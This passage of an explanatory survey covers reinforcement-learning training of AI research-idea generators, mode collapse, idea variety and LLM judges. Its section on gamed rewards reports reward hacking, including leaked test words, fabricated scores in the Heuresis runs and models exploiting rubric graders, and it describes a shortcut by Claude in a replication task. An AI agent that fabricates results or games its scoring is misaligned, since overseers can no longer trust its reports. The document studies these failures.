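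The generator's reasoning before each idea also became much shorter, although the ideas stayed about the same length. Early in training, the ideas with the longest reasoning ran successfully less often than those with the shortest. The researchers suspect that training favoured shorter reasoning because longer reasoning led to more complicated ideas, which failed more often.

The higher averages may be only weak evidence that the ideas improved. The pre-training baseline has a loss of 3.255, which gives a reward of 0.307. If every idea that ran had matched the baseline, an average of 0.194 would mean that 63% of ideas ran, and 0.246 would mean that 80% did. The generator could have achieved the whole increase by learning to avoid broken code.

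An invented example shows why a higher average doesn't mean a better best idea. Suppose a safe idea always scores 50, while a bold one scores 70 one time in ten and otherwise fails and scores 0. The average bold idea scores only 7. But a scientist who tries many ideas can keep the best and discard the rest, and the expected score of the best of n bold ideas is

70 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

| Ideas tried | Best safe idea | Best bold idea, on average |
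|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 7 |
| 10 | 50 | 46 |
| 20 | 50 | 61 |
| 128 | 50 | 70 |

With 12 or more ideas, the bold ones are the better choice, but GRPO would train the generator to stop proposing them. In a batch of 64 safe and 64 bold ideas, the average score is 28.5. Each safe idea scores 21.5 points above that average. About 6 bold ideas score 41.5 points above it, but the other 58 score 28.5 points below it. Unless the generator can predict which bold ideas will work, the failures outweigh the successes and the update makes bold ideas rarer.

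A builder could reward only the best idea in each batch, but this would also reward lucky runs. To avoid this, the program would have to repeat the winning experiment before giving the reward, which would take more compute.

### Keeping a variety of methods

Si and colleagues tried three remedies on the post-training task and stopped each early because it brought no clear gain. The first added earlier ideas and their results to the prompt. The second rewarded longer output, which kept the reasoning from shrinking but didn't raise the total reward. The third penalised ideas that shared many words with those of the previous round, which kept the wording varied but didn't markedly improve performance over the original run.

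Varied wording may be the wrong target. *REI* (Zou, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained a generator to propose improvements to software such as recommender systems, which choose what to show each customer. The reward came from a verifier, a model that had learned from a project's past successes and failures to predict whether a change would help. During training, the generator described the same few methods in different words, so measures of the wording changed by only 2–8% while measures of the variety of methods changed by 18–29%.

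A more accurate verifier made the narrowing worse. The table shows how often each verifier ranked two ideas correctly by their actual gains, and what share of the trained generator's output came from its most common family of methods.

| Verifier | Pairs ranked correctly | Share of the favourite family |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 55% | 49.1% |
| Medium | 67% | 58.8% |
| Strong | 83% | 62.5% |

The verifier's measurements were accurate: the favourite methods did tend to score higher. Their advantage was moderate, but GRPO made them dominate the ideas, so better measurement can't be relied on to prevent mode collapse. On the training task, both the average reward and the best of eight ideas improved. On other tasks, the average fell slightly and the best of eight hardly changed.

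Their remedy sorts ideas by method and subtracts part of the advantage that a whole family enjoys:

new reward = R − β × s × φ

where R is the idea's reward, s is the standard deviation of rewards in its group, β sets the strength of the correction, and φ is how far the family's usual reward lies above the average family's, in standard deviations. The best idea from each family keeps its original reward.

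Suppose three ideas change the loss formula and score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, while a fourth models customers' separate interests and scores 0.6. If β is 1 and φ is 2 for the loss-formula family, the correction is about 0.22. The first idea keeps its 0.9, but the next two drop to 0.58 and 0.48, so the fourth idea moves up to second place.

Zou and colleagues tested the ideas by implementing them on an industrial recommender system. The correction raised the success rate from 0.68 to 0.69 with one attempt and from 0.79 to 0.83 with three. The larger gain with three attempts makes sense, because variety should help more when several ideas can be tried. Human experts reached 0.32 and 0.49, but the trained generator had an advantage because it had learned from past changes to such software.

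### Does variety improve research results?

Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent*, examined 11,000 runs on MLE-bench, a set of 75 past machine-learning competitions. They measured variety from the kinds of model an agent planned to train in its first five or so ideas:

H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

where p is the share of plans that use each kind of model. If an agent plans the same kind every time, H is 0. If it divides its plans equally among four kinds, H is 2. Variety correlated with the rate of winning medals at 0.57. However, the agents formed two clusters, with the stronger language models showing both more variety and better results, so ability could explain much of the correlation.

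The researchers therefore ran an experiment with DeepSeek R1 on 22 of the competitions. They told one version of each agent to vary its ideas and the other to propose similar ones. Asking for similar ideas lowered the medal rate from 45.5% to 38.6% with one search method and from 47.0% to 38.6% with the other.

About half of the drop came from two competitions on converting written text into its spoken form. The low-variety agents repeatedly tried to use the model T5 and ran out of time. The varied agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they also tried other methods that worked. Part of the benefit of variety was therefore having alternatives when the agent couldn't carry out a plan, which may matter less as agents become better programmers. The low-variety instructions also left out a request for ideas of different complexity, so the experiment changed more than variety.

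Reinforcement learning can still produce a more useful generator. *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) describes a small model trained this way on 1,000 situations from ten MLE-bench tasks. The paper reports better results on 51 other tasks with the trained model's advice than with the untrained model's. The range of situations may have helped, since Si and colleagues trained on only one prompt per task.

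### Models start with a narrower range than people

Training can only reinforce ideas that the generator already produces. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) compared the ideas in 11,683 papers with ideas from nine language models. The papers came from three machine-learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, the researchers identified four to eight earlier works that probably led to it, and gave the models the titles and abstracts of those works. Another model then classified every idea by the gap it addressed and by how it addressed that gap, using seven categories for each.

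| Kind of idea | Published papers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated by connecting separate lines of work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Mainly combines or unifies existing methods | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |

In a closer look at two of the models, their most common operation was to "integrate" things, which they did in 34.2% of their ideas, compared with 2.4% in human ideas. People replaced one part of a method more often than the models did (9.1% of ideas compared with 0.9%). The two models' ideas for the same paper were also more similar to each other than to the human idea.

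The gap widened when the models reasoned before answering. The share of ideas that were about connecting separate work rose from 49.7% to 71.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 52.2% to 59.1% for a second model. Keeping a generator's reasoning long during training would therefore not necessarily keep its ideas varied.

People had some advantages in the comparison. They could draw on failed attempts and conversations that the models had no access to, and their ideas had survived experiments and peer review. The models answered a single prompt, so an agent that reads widely and revises its ideas might show a smaller gap. But the gap appeared in all nine models, and giving two of them summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts made it slightly larger.

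### Measured rewards can be gamed

Several times during early development of the pre-training task, code changes let the network see words it was supposed to predict. This lowered the measured error without making the network better at predicting text. Si and colleagues blocked it by making the final test reveal one word at a time. They also kept the test's settings fixed, and in the post-training task they put the scoring code in a separate file that the system could not change.

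These precautions stop known kinds of cheating in a program the researchers understand well. An agent that designs its own experiments may also write the code that scores them, which gives it many more ways to cheat. *Heuresis* (2026), which compared ways of searching for machine-learning ideas, reports 40 confirmed fabrications in 1,628 scored runs, or about 2.5%. That rate matters in a search that keeps only the highest scores, because a fabricated score can be arbitrarily high.

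Even a correctly measured result can be misleading. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan and Paragiri, 2026) shows that an average score can improve while the underlying pattern reverses. For example, a model of bee survival might predict better across the whole country because it improves in regions with many hives, but get the effect of cold winters backwards in the mountains. A search that uses only the average score would accept this model.

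Si and colleagues' system also didn't check whether the best ideas still work with larger models or other data. A generator could learn tricks that help only in a 25-minute run, even if the reward measured every run correctly.

### Grading how an agent experiments

Some research tasks require experiments but have no single number to maximise. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* uses replication as such a task. Its agent, Faraday, reads a paper with one results figure removed and has an hour to reproduce the finding on a fraction of one processor. The original experiment is often too large for this, so Faraday has to design a smaller one that tests the same claim.

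The researchers made 310 of these tasks from 100 papers and trained Faraday on 242 of them. Faraday is a fairly small model with 27 billion parameters that directs a much larger coding agent, OpenAI's Codex. For each task, a language model writes a rubric without seeing the missing figure. A second one then inspects the code, can run it again, and scores five things:

- how closely the new figure matches the original
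- how well the results support the paper's claim
- whether the experiment tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its computing time
- whether it followed its instructions without cheating

Training uses the average of three such judgments.

By this judge's scores, Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex working alone on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the 68 held-out tasks, which came from scientific fields it hadn't trained on. In one example, the paper's figure showed whether an agent could learn skills in Minecraft and use them on new tasks. Faraday ran the learning phase, but Claude supplied a ready-made library of skills, so its run didn't test whether the agent could learn them. A reward based only on matching the figure could have favoured Claude's shortcut.

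The judge is again the weak point. Its rankings of replications agreed with experts' at 0.19, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. Two experts agreed with each other at 0.30, and two runs of the judge agreed at 0.66. The researchers had picked the cases on which this judge and a simpler one disagreed most, so agreement on typical cases is probably higher. But a judge that agrees with itself much more than with people can repeat the same mistakes and steadily train an agent toward them.

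Experts also examined 41 cases in which the judge strongly favoured Faraday, and preferred it to both rivals in 29. This confirms many of the judge's clearest verdicts, but it doesn't show that people would prefer Faraday on average. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* suggests that judging a whole piece of work afterwards may lead to less reward hacking than using a formula fixed in advance, because the target is less definite. The rubric-trained models that learned to exploit their graders are a reason to treat this suggestion with caution. However, Faraday's judge can check its verdict by running the code, which a judge of proposals can't do.

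### Which problem deserves the experiment?

Even a perfect measurement can only compare ideas for a problem that someone has already chosen. In Si and colleagues' experiments, people decided that training a small language model quickly was worth thousands of runs. The score could show that one idea made training faster than another did, but not whether speed mattered more than finding out why the faster method works. It also couldn't show whether an idea was new, and several of the models' ideas closely resembled papers published in the previous three months. Shahhosseini and colleagues point out that most methods for generating scientific ideas assume a fixed objective, so they don't produce new questions.

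Researchers have to choose a direction before they have anything to measure. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) gave eight models the goal and results of a recent machine-learning paper and two possible next directions, one recommended in that paper and the other taken from a similar paper. Across 80 such pairs, the models chose the original paper's direction in both orders of presentation 45.0–67.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They chose the other direction in both orders 15.0–36.2% of the time. In a pilot with ten people, who saw each pair in only one order, 61.1% of choices matched the original paper's direction.

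The paper's direction isn't necessarily the better one, and no quick experiment could show which is. An agent could pursue both directions and compare the results, but a faster training method and an explanation of a strange error can't be measured in the same unit, so someone still has to decide how much each is worth.

Rewarding only measurable success could also make an agent avoid important problems where success is hard to measure, because its average reward would be higher on questions with quick tests and many easy improvements. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* makes the related argument that improvements found by optimizing a fixed score tend not to carry over to other problems. It supports this with the stepping-stone argument for novelty search.

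### Judged interest to explore, results to accept

In a hybrid system, a judge can choose which questions to investigate, and the generator can propose several kinds of answer to each. A finding enters the agent's records only if it passes an experimental test that the judge can't influence.

Rewarding experimental results reduces the damage when the generator fools the judge. Suppose an agent can test 100 of its 10,000 ideas, and the judge's top 100 are all worthless ideas that the generator has made sound impressive. If the judge had the final say, the agent would accept all 100. With an experimental test that passes 5% of false claims, it accepts about five. The damage is still serious, because the agent has used all 100 experiments and found nothing useful.

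People can also choose the problems for AI to work on. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) measured the variety of product ideas as one minus the average similarity between them. Variety was 0.739 when a person picked the problem and AI proposed the solution, compared with 0.575 when an AI agent twice refined its own ideas to make them bolder. People working without AI produced the most varied ideas. These results may not apply to research questions, but choosing a problem takes much less of a scientist's time than rating every solution.

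*Heuresis* comes closest to a direct test of hybrids. It compared six search strategies over 3,222 scored runs in three areas of machine learning. The strategies included a simple search for the best score, a quality-diversity search, a curiosity-driven search and one modelled on OMNI. Every strategy scored its ideas by running them. The choice of strategy affected how good, varied and novel the ideas were, but no strategy found ideas that were both highly novel and among the best. No idea received the top rating for originality, and only one of the more novel ideas reached the top ten by performance.

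Hybrids therefore don't yet overcome the trade-off between novelty and performance, at least in these areas. This may be partly because a new method competes against ones that people have refined for years. If the agent accepts only results that beat the best known score, it will discard a new method before anyone has had time to improve it. A system can instead accept a result as true without requiring it to be the best, and let the judge decide whether the method deserves more work.

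The experiments can also show when the judge's ratings have stopped predicting which ideas work. A builder could reserve ten of every hundred tests for ideas picked at random and check whether the judge's choices still succeed more often. Detecting a small difference takes many tests, and the comparison can't show whether the successful ideas were worth having, so people would still need to read a sample of the results.
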